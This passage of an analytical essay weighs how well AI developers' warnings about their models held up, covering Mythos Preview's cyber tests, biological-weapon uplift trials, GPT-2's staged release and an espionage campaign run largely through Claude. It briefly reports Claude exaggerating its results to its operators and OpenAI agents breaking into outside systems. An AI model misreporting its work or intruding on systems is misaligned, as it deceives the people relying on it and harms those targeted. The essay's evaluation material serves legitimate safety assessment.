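Britain took a milder course. On 15 May the finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) warned in a joint statement, published by the FCA, that current models could already outdo a skilled human practitioner at cyber tasks. They told firms to repair flaws faster and consider automated defences. In a footnote they said they were bringing existing messages together and did not intend to create new expectations. Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo (2026) report in *UK banks, sector supervisors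 eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate* that the two regulators had no plans to regulate AI in the financial sector.

| Measure in 2026 | Connection to Mythos | Earlier work or other causes |
|---|---|---|
| British joint statement, 15 May | Followed a month of talks about Mythos, but does not name it | Repeats existing guidance |
| US executive order, 2 June | Mythos sped it up | Voluntary testing began under Biden |
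| US export controls, 12–30 June | Covered newer models, one of them a successor to Mythos | Officials had found ways to misuse the models |
| White House Accord, 29 September | No direct link reported | A run of AI safety failures |

Some other measures from these months were not responses to Mythos, though they could be mistaken for them. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank said in April it was testing whether AI systems might all sell at once and worsen a market fall, a risk unrelated to software flaws. On 5 June the US government directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their products. Chatham House notes that some experts connect this directive to the Pentagon's legal fight with Anthropic.

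The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the most prominent of the later measures. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed this one-page set of voluntary promises, which includes outside audits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents it as Washington's answer to a series of safety failures. By then OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems. Actual harm is much better evidence than a company's description of what its model might do, and it would be a mistake to credit the Accord to an announcement made nearly six months earlier.

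### The biology warnings of 2023

Three years earlier, Congress had heard a developer's warning about biological weapons that had even less public evidence behind it. On 25 July 2023, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might be able to supply all the missing knowledge needed for a large-scale biological attack. He was extrapolating from a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts, which found that the models of the day could fill in some of the difficult steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Anthropic had privately briefed officials, and it published a short account of the study the next day, but it released no results that outsiders could reproduce.

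The public evidence was thin. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), by Emily Soice, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour, and the chatbots suggested four viruses that might cause a pandemic. No comparison group did the same task with a search engine, so the exercise could not show whether the chatbots helped more than a search engine would have. Making a weapon would also take many more steps than listing viruses.

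President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order also called for assessments of how AI might help people make biological weapons, and required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders. The first controlled trials of whether AI gives people such help came out about three months later.

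It is hard to say how much of this was due to Amodei's testimony. Four days before he spoke, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, had promised the White House that they would test their models for biological risks. Guidance on screening DNA orders had existed since 2010. As with Mythos, the warning probably added urgency and detail to work that officials had already started.

Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so for political reasons, not because the trials had settled the question about biology. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule but had not finished it. AGORA, a database of AI rules, now marks the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

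Some of the work that the order called for survived. In March 2025 the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published a study concluding that existing AI tools could help design simple biological molecules but not an entirely new virus. Trump told officials in May to revise or replace the DNA screening rules, and in July his administration's AI plan again called for screening by suppliers to federally funded researchers. Screening is useful even if chatbots add nothing to the danger, because some people could misuse synthetic DNA without them, whereas the only justification for the reporting limits was the possible danger from AI.

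Amodei's 2023 warning was also harder to test than Anthropic's April 2026 claim about Mythos. The Mythos claim was about an existing model, and a government institute checked it within about a week. Amodei's warning was mainly about models that nobody had built, so no experiment in October 2023 could have confirmed or refuted it. Waiting for proof would have meant waiting until the dangerous models existed.

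### When acting on an unproven claim pays

A simple rule shows when officials should act before they know whether a claim is true. Let p be the chance that it is true, L the loss that would follow if it is, e the share of that loss that the action would avert, and c the cost of the action. Acting is better than never acting if:

p × e × L > c

Suppose the loss would be $100 billion if the claim is true, and that an action costing $0.5 billion would avert 10% of it, saving $10 billion. Acting is then worthwhile if the probability that the claim is true is above 5% (0.5 ÷ 10), so an official could be right to act even while thinking the claim very probably false.

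A false alarm may have a further cost, because people may pay less attention to the next warning. Call this cost f. It arises only if the claim is false, which has a probability of 1 − p, so the condition becomes:

p × e × L > c + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives a threshold of (c + f) ÷ (e × L + f). If f is $0.4 billion, another illustrative figure, the threshold is 0.9 ÷ 10.4, or about 8.7%.

Officials often have a third choice, which is to wait for a test and act only if it confirms the claim. Suppose the test is reliable and acting after it would still be worthwhile, though less effective. Leaving out the cost in trust, acting immediately is better only if:

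p × (e now − e later) × L > (1 − p) × c

The left side is the extra loss averted by starting early, and the right side is the money wasted if the claim is false. If a week's delay reduces the share averted from 10% to 9%, the threshold rises to 33%. If the delay reduces the share to 5%, the threshold is only about 9%. An expensive measure that would be worth taking if no test were coming can therefore be worth postponing when a good test is a week away.

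The share averted, e, also depends on whether anyone can act. The Trump administration had cut CISA's staff and funding before Mythos appeared. When CISA finally got the model in June, the White House had not set clear rules for using it, according to Defense One (2026). If the people warned lack the staff or tools to respond, e stays close to zero, and the warning is worth little however large the estimated danger.

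The rule has a serious weakness when p and L both come mainly from the developer. If the claimed loss in the example rises from $100 billion to $1 trillion, the basic threshold falls from 5% to 0.5%. Almost any claim would justify action if whoever made it described a big enough disaster. Officials therefore need their own estimate of the loss, made by people who know how banks or power stations fail. Bessent and Powell could judge fairly well how an attack would spread through the banks, although they were poorly placed to judge the model.

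### Whether false alarms weaken later warnings

The $0.4 billion for lost trust was an invented figure. Research on weather warnings offers some evidence on whether the real cost is large, but the results conflict.

The strongest evidence for a large effect comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter. They studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and compared places where false alarms were common with places where they were rarer. After they allowed for other differences, an increase of one standard deviation in the share of warnings that were false was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. People who had lived through many false alarms may have been slower to take shelter, but this is an inference, because Simmons and Sutter measured casualties and not what people did.

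About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states. The false alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether that person took protective action, and most people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. But in an earlier study, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves.

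Studies of other hazards mostly suggest that false alarms have a small effect on whether people heed later warnings. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents of the Carolinas who faced two hurricanes in the summer of 1996. The evacuation for the first proved unnecessary, but this had little influence on whether people left for the second. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had volunteers decide whether to salt roads against ice. More false alarms made people somewhat less likely to follow the advice, but telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than moderately reducing false alarms did.

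False alarms probably do some damage, but usually not enough to justify keeping quiet about a serious danger. In the example above, if a false alarm cost $0.1 billion in lost trust, the threshold for acting would be 5.9%. Even a loss of $2 billion, four times the cost of the action, would raise it only to about 21%. LeClerc and Joslyn's result also suggests that officials could easily reduce the damage by stating a probability. If they warned of a 10% chance of serious attacks, they would have less to explain after a false alarm than if they had simply sounded alarmed.

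Tornado warnings are an imperfect guide to AI warnings, however. People usually learn within an hour whether a tornado has arrived, and they know that the forecaster has nothing to sell. A warning about an AI model may stay unresolved for months, and if banks repair their systems and no attack comes, nobody can easily tell whether the warning was false or the repairs worked. Bessent and Powell also spoke to only a handful of executives, who employ security teams and can ask questions, so a false alarm would probably have damaged trust less than one broadcast to the whole country.

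### Cheap steps and lasting ones

The probability needed to justify acting varies greatly with the measure. For the same illustrative loss of $100 billion, a round of briefings that costs $1 million and averts only 0.1% of the loss would save $100 million if the claim were true, so it is worth its cost if the claim has more than a 1% chance of being true. A ban that costs $20 billion and averts 40% of the loss is worth its cost only if that chance is above 50%. The meeting of 7 April was easy to justify on Anthropic's word alone, but a ban would have needed much better evidence.

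Some precautions are useful even if the claim that prompted them is false. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) gave companies much the same advice as the British institute, including prompt software patching and tight access controls, and added that they should check their suppliers. The law firm acknowledged that none of this was new. Ordinary criminals exploit unpatched software every day, so a bank that followed the advice would have benefited even if the claims about Mythos had proved false.

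These steps had limits because banks could not install repairs that did not exist yet. Anthropic said at the launch that software makers had repaired fewer than 1% of the serious flaws Mythos had found. In April, banks could do little except prepare to install repairs quickly when they came.

A measure that officials can easily reverse may still do harm while it lasts. The June export controls ended after 18 days, but until then Anthropic's customers, including defenders who wanted to use the models to find flaws, lost access to both. Chatham House reports that the European Union lost access to Mythos only days after Anthropic had offered it, and argues that the unpredictability was itself bad for investors and for security. When a government imposes and removes controls within three weeks, companies also learn not to rely on either decision.

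Because licences would apply to many future models and not only to the one that caused the alarm, officials considering a permanent rule need to ask how likely it is that some developer will soon build a dangerous model. That can be very likely even if one company has exaggerated. By the time Trump signed his order in June, OpenAI had given selected partners GPT-5.5 Cyber, whose abilities CSIS describes as similar to those of Mythos. The case for licensing by then depended on how often a licensing office would stop a harmful release and how often it would delay a useful one, rather than on whether Anthropic had been right in April. The response to Mythos had produced almost no evidence about how often either would happen.

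## What independent testing later found

Four famous claims have been public long enough to look back on: OpenAI's warning about its text generator GPT-2, the warnings that chatbots could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic's report of a largely automated espionage campaign, and its announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders could test some claims within days or months, but more than a year after the espionage report, they still cannot check its main figures.

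### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fluent text. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

Outside research largely supported what OpenAI had said about GPT-2's writing. Cornell University researchers working with the company asked people to rate the credibility of the model's output, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In October 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, sent 1,001 comments written by GPT-2 to a US government consultation on health insurance, more than half of the total it received. People who later tried to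 tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss withdrew the comments afterwards.

Malicious use was much harder to find than that demonstration. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Irene Solaiman and colleagues reported in the company's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that people had discussed misusing GPT-2 in public online forums, but that monitoring had found no direct misuse there. This is fairly weak evidence that GPT-2 wasn't being misused, since competent spammers don't disclose their methods in public forums.

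The staged release probably explains little of the lack of harm. In August 2019 two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-size model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Anyone determined to misuse such a model could have had one more than two months before the official release in November made it available to everyone. In May 2024 OpenAI reported stopping five covert influence campaigns that had used its much stronger later models, and said that using them had not gained the campaigns much of an audience. OpenAI had identified a real kind of misuse in 2019, but it overestimated how much damage GPT-2 itself would do.

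### Planning a biological attack on paper

The first two controlled trials of whether AI helps people make biological weapons appeared in January 2024, six months after Amodei's testimony to the Senate. Participants wrote plans, but neither trial tested whether the plans would work.

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND, an American research organisation, had twelve small teams play attackers for up to seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight could also use a chatbot. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were.

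OpenAI's trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. OpenAI randomly gave some people in each group GPT-4 as well as internet access. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. The two trials make a large effect from the chatbots of 2023 unlikely, but they were too small to rule out a modest one.

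By 2025 the evidence looked more worrying, though it was still thin. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping people make weapons. Part of the reason was a trial in which people using the model scored 63% for a written plan and people with only the internet scored 25%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) confirms that such trials contributed to the decision, but criticizes earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that its model had crossed its threshold, as it had done for earlier models, but it did not say that Opus 4 had crossed it.

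OpenAI reasoned similarly in July 2025, when it gave its ChatGPT agent the "High" rating for biology as a precaution. It said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Much of the case for concern came from testing models without human users. OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems in their own specialties, as METR (2026) notes in a post about the questions such scores leave unanswered. Both companies had said only that they couldn't rule out that chatbots now helped novices make weapons, but a newspaper reader could easily have taken either announcement as a finding that they did.

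### Novices in a real laboratory

Writing a good plan is different from doing the work by hand. Ethan Romero-Severson and colleagues ran an early hands-on pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The first large trial came out in February 2026, about two and a half years after Amodei's warning.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone attempted the same standard tasks, which together represent the work of making a virus. The graders did not know which group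 a sample came from. One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, but neither funder had authority over the design.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

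Experts had expected a much bigger effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology and 30 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The forecasters overestimated both how well novices would do without AI and how much the models would help them.

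AI helped far more when the work stayed on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, and accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI. On three of the four tests that had expert results for comparison, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, without random assignment. The models often scored higher on their own than when a novice used them. A novice may not be able to tell whether an answer is right. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests, based on both studies, that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

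### What the null result leaves open

The laboratory trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. They also warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

The models are also out of date. Participants spent most of their time on systems such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and developers have released several generations since. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biology tasks that also require software skills, reports that leading models match or exceed human experts. In one experiment, an OpenAI model from 2025 wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. If robots can do more of the handling, a trial of people's own lab work will be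 a weaker guide to what they can achieve. Users may also get better at using the models. Two fifths of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, though doing so would probably have got them better help.

Other features of the trial made the task easier than a real attack. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and they split the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the steps, so even a clear success in the trial would have been far from producing a weapon.

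The laboratory trial began almost exactly two years after Amodei's testimony and is evidence against the early end of his two-to-three-year range, at least for novices. The three-year mark passed in July 2026, and no laboratory trial of comparable size has yet appeared for that summer's models.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which 527 non-experts, 139 of them in the biology part, planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks with or without an unreleased model. The researchers found no material uplift for biology. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. A model could therefore give some real help without meeting that standard.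 The same model did provide material uplift for radiological weapons, and the developer added safeguards and retested it before release.

In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection published a small trial of its model Beam. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the participants' plans in a laboratory. The comparison group used another recent model, Kimi K3. This design can show whether Beam adds to the danger from models already available, but two equally dangerous models would also produce a null result. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

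The biology warnings have turned out partly right. Models can now provide much of the knowledge that once took years of training to learn, and novices can use some of it in tasks done at a computer. Nobody has shown that this lets novices make anything dangerous, and nobody has published a study that could show it for the newest models.

### Anthropic's espionage report

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. It said Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Anthropic had detected the activity in September and banned the accounts.

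Security researchers had little to examine. Intrusion reports usually list indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints left by the intruder, so that other organisations can search their systems for them. Anthropic published none and did not name the targets. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised the report for this and said it described off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else did. Anthropic soon had to correct its statement that the attackers made thousands of requests per second. It had meant thousands of requests in all, often several per second.

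The figure of 80% to 90% is especially hard to interpret. Counting commands would give the machine a high share of almost any automated attack, even one that used ordinary hacking scripts, while counting decisions about whom to attack and what to steal would make the human share look much larger. Anthropic did not publish a method that would let outsiders repeat the calculation, and they would also need its logs.

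Outside experts could confirm that the attack was technically plausible, since the tools it relied on were widely available, but not who was behind it, how many intrusions succeeded or how much Claude did unaided. Later tests of stronger models make the account easier to believe, but they can't establish what happened in September 2025. According to the report, Claude often exaggerated its results to its operators, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, which gave a reason to doubt that fully automatic attacks had arrived.

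### Mythos Preview in the testers' hands

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first results on Mythos Preview on 13 April 2026, six days after Anthropic's announcement. The model succeeded at 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete the 32-step simulated intrusion, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

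With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The testers also gave the model access to the network at the start, and there were no active defenders. Mythos Preview never finished the test on a second simulated network, which included industrial equipment. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure shows little about its skill with industrial systems.

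A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first in 3 of 10, the same as the original Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) dates the AISI report to 13 May. Anthropic had changed the model without changing its name, so a statement about "Mythos Preview" that was correct in April was out of date by mid-May.

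CAISI, the American centre, compared the model with its rivals in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report mainly about a Chinese model. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in building an exploit for a known flaw, and CTF-Archive is a set of hard capture-the-flag problems.

| Score | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57.2% | 40.7% | 38.1% | 21.4% |
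| CTF-Archive | 65.6% | 70.5% | 48.4% | 39.3% |

Mythos Preview was far ahead at building exploits. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the capture-the-flag problems, but both scores have standard errors of nearly 3 points, so the difference could well be chance. Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified the results. The centre's figures are better evidence because it ran the test itself. It switched off some of the American models' safeguards for the test.

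Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws, and the evidence for the two differs. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). Epoch AI attributes sceptics' claims that GPT-5.5 was just as good partly to comparisons with an early version of Mythos Preview and partly to tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

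Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. Companies with access reported many more serious vulnerabilities, but Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. In curl, a widely used program that people and AI tools had already searched thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Elsewhere it seems to have raised fewer false alarms than earlier models, which saves reviewers a lot of time.

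The British exercises left open whether the model could beat real defences. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes an experiment in which the consultancy Booz Allen set models against a defended network. Only Claude Mythos took full control of it. Booz Allen at first gave the models no supporting software, and, as the headline suggests, the ranking changed once it added some. Real attackers would use any software that helped.

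Other developers caught up quickly. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot was about to publish. It completed the 32-step intrusion in 1 of 10 attempts, which four publicly released closed models had also completed by then. Kimi K3 was still well behind in building exploits. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did for about half of the 41 flaws in the test. AISI found a similar lag for GLM-5.2, which in June performed about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6 had in February.

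### What happened when companies used it

The best evidence for real software is Mosk's study of Project Glasswing. His main comparison is between 13 American organisations with access and 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude from all its models. He measured how much each group's monthly disclosures of vulnerabilities grew after the launch in April 2026 and took the difference, so that anything affecting both groups equally cancels out. The difference was 0.784 in natural logarithms, which means the organisations with access disclosed about 120% more vulnerabilities than they otherwise would have, or about 36 extra per organisation each month.

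High-impact flaws increased even more, to about two and a half times the expected number. The companies' own security teams went from finding about 4 flaws a month per company to 32, which suggests that the model was finding new flaws and the companies weren't just clearing a backlog. The companies fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. But Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, most of them still undisclosed, so there may be a backlog of repairs that Mosk can't see.

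The size of the effect depends on the comparison group. The estimated increase is only about 40% when compared with 26 large companies outside China, and its statistical significance depends on the test. That comparison stops in May because some of the 26 may have received access in June. Disclosures were still rising over the summer, so the shorter period may explain some of the gap between 40% and 120%. Differences between Chinese and American firms that are unrelated to Mythos may also explain some of it.

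Mosk also checked whether attackers used the newly published flaws. Relative to the Chinese firms, the share that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, mostly because the number of disclosures rose. Before the launch, the 13 organisations disclosed about 377 vulnerabilities a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7%, within three months. Another 470 or so monthly disclosures that attackers ignored would lower that share to 0.8% without any
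change in the number exploited. The number of exploited flaws did not change significantly relative to the companies outside China, and Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established. His data rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

The study has other limits. Anthropic chose the participants, and nobody can observe how many flaws remain undiscovered. Mosk measures only what Mythos Preview added to the AI tools other firms already had, and he can't see whether users installed the repairs. Most importantly, defenders got the model first in a restricted release, so the study can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

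### Right about the ability, wrong about the harm

A test of a model measures only its ability, which is one of several conditions for a disaster. Somebody must also want to cause harm, get hold of the model, use it competently and overcome the target's defences. As an invented example, suppose a model certainly has the ability, and a hostile group has a 50% chance of obtaining it, a 30% chance of then using it well and a 30% chance of then getting past the defences. The chance of a successful attack is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 4.5%. A developer can therefore describe its model accurately and still give a misleading impression of the danger.

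GPT-2 fits this pattern, and so far Mythos Preview does too. The tests confirmed most of what Anthropic had said about exploitation, but the feared wave of attacks has not shown up in Mosk's data. Analysts quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said in June that many AI-written exploits they had seen in real use were still poor, because attackers lacked the skill to use the models well. This may change as people practise and open models improve, so the predicted harm could still come.

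The espionage report is the exception. If it is accurate, attackers did real damage with ordinary tools and a model much weaker than Mythos Preview. Harm depends a good deal on who is using a model, and the model's best test score can overstate or understate that harm.

### Why four cases give no rate of exaggeration

Four claims are too few to show how often developers exaggerate. Even if two of the four were exaggerated and the four were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

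The famous claims are far from a random sample, because people remember them for being dramatic. Suppose that 20 of 100 claims are exaggerated, and that half of the exaggerated claims become famous but only a tenth of the sound ones do. That leaves 10 famous exaggerated claims and 8 famous sound ones. A reader who knew only the famous claims would put the rate of exaggeration at 56%, nearly three times the true rate of 20%. The bias could also run the other way, if sound claims become famous when events confirm them.

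It is hard even to count how many of these claims were accurate. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview was right about the model's ability to exploit flaws, but its claim about how much better the model was at finding them is unproven, and its claim about harm is hard to judge because the restricted release was meant to prevent that harm. Two people who agree on every fact could score the announcement differently, one as accurate and the other as exaggerated. Some claims are also easier to check than others. An outside panel had assessed Anthropic's lattice papers by the day they came out, whereas the espionage report may never be resolved. Leaving out unresolved claims would bias the estimated share of accurate claims if developers exaggerate more when nobody can check.

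A usable estimate of how often developers' claims hold up under testing would need a complete list of those claims over some period, including the routine ones in system cards, and rules for judging them written before the results were known. No such list appears to exist.

| Claim | First independent evidence | The ability | The harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 writes convincing text that people will misuse (February 2019) | About 6 months | Largely confirmed | Little misuse found |
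| AI could soon supply the missing knowledge for a biological attack (July 2023) | 6 months on paper, 31 months in a laboratory | Strong on a computer; no significant gain for novices in the laboratory with mid-2025 models | None shown; newest models untested in a large laboratory trial |
| Claude did 80–90% of an espionage campaign (November 2025) | None published | Plausible, share of the work unconfirmed | A few intrusions, by Anthropic's account only |
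| Mythos Preview is a leap in finding and exploiting flaws (April 2026) | 6 days | Confirmed for exploiting, less clear for finding | No significant change in exploited flaws under restricted release |

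## Why a developer might overstate danger

Critics of AI companies have long argued that frightening claims are good for business. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's presentation of Claude Mythos "fear-based marketing". As a competitor, he had an obvious interest in belittling Mythos, and by early June OpenAI was itself offering a hacking model only to selected partners. But people with no competing model to sell make the same accusation.

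### The alleged gains

The most obvious gain is attention. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, links a jump in Anthropic's share price on 30 November 2026 to the rumours about broken encryption. He argues that the publicity alone was enough to revive the shares, though he admits that many factors were at work.

Warnings may also attract investment. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), Richard Seymour argues that a technology able to wipe out humanity must be very important, so a warning of extinction is also an argument for spending a large share of society's resources on it. Developers can even use the danger to justify carrying on, by saying that less careful people would build the technology if they stopped. Seymour uses the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for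 criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball likewise calls extinction by AI a story that the industry imposed.

Customers may take danger as a sign that a model is powerful. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, some people thought it was a publicity stunt. In *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, Solnit (2026) explains their suspicion by noting that destructive power is still power, which many people find exciting. A company choosing software could also take danger as a sign of ability, because a model that can find flaws in well-tested programs is probably good at writing programs too. A warning about hacking can therefore work as an advertisement to programmers.

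The last alleged gain is regulation that hurts competitors more than it hurts the company asking for it. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at Princeton University, makes this case in "The Fake A.I. Freakout We Fall for Every Time", a guest essay in the *New York Times* of 5 December 2026. According to *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay (Parekh, 2026), she describes a cycle in which a panic about AI spreads, the leading developers call for rules to slow the most advanced models, and their proposed rules would mainly hold back their competitors. Tufekci supports regulation in general, but doubts that these rules would make anyone safer.

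Fixed costs give the argument some force. Suppose audits and reports cost every developer $50 million a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to figures relayed in *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Anthropic would therefore pay less than 0.1% of its revenue, while a developer with revenue of $200 million would pay a quarter. But the rules that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November were for the most powerful systems, so small developers might be exempt. Tufekci also points out that encryption weaknesses are mathematics, which anyone can discover while the leading developers pause. If so, a pause would help competitors it didn't bind, and self-interest would be an odd reason for a company to seek one.

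According to Parekh, Tufekci concedes that she can't prove the companies engineer the panics, but claims that they profit from them. She also claims that Anthropic could have ended the encryption rumour with one post but stayed silent while its shares rose. This charge differs from overstatement, because Anthropic had made no public claim to have broken RSA. It let other people's exaggeration stand, though it may have been unable to deny the rumours honestly.

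Tufekci's examples also vary a good deal. She attributes the November outages to old, brittle software, so they fit her description of a fake panic, but no developer had caused alarm by claiming that a model was responsible. In the July episode, OpenAI's agents did break into outside systems. On the day her essay appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their models had found weaknesses in encryption that people still use.

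She makes a better argument when she asks why companies that are so worried don't slow down, since they are in the lead. Anthropic did delay training its next model by at least six weeks, but Parekh notes that it wanted the law to impose a delay of 60 to 90 days on everyone. That request is poor evidence of the company's motive. A cynic will see a company making a small sacrifice and demanding a larger one from its competitors, but a sincere developer might ask for the same thing because slowing down alone may only hand the lead to someone less careful.

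### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use the term cheap talk for a statement that the speaker gives up nothing to make and the listener can't check. Cheap talk can still carry information if people make the statement more often when it is true. A listener can calculate how much with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that before any announcement, an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has a dangerous model. A developer that has one announces it 90% of the time. A developer that doesn't have one makes the same announcement 30% of the time, because it wants the attention or has misread its own tests. After an announcement, the chance that the claim is true is:

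(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 ÷ 0.42 = 43%

The announcement has more than doubled the probability the investor assigns to the developer having a dangerous model, but the claim is still more likely false than true. Developers without such a model outnumber those with one by four to one, so together they make many false claims even if each does so only occasionally.

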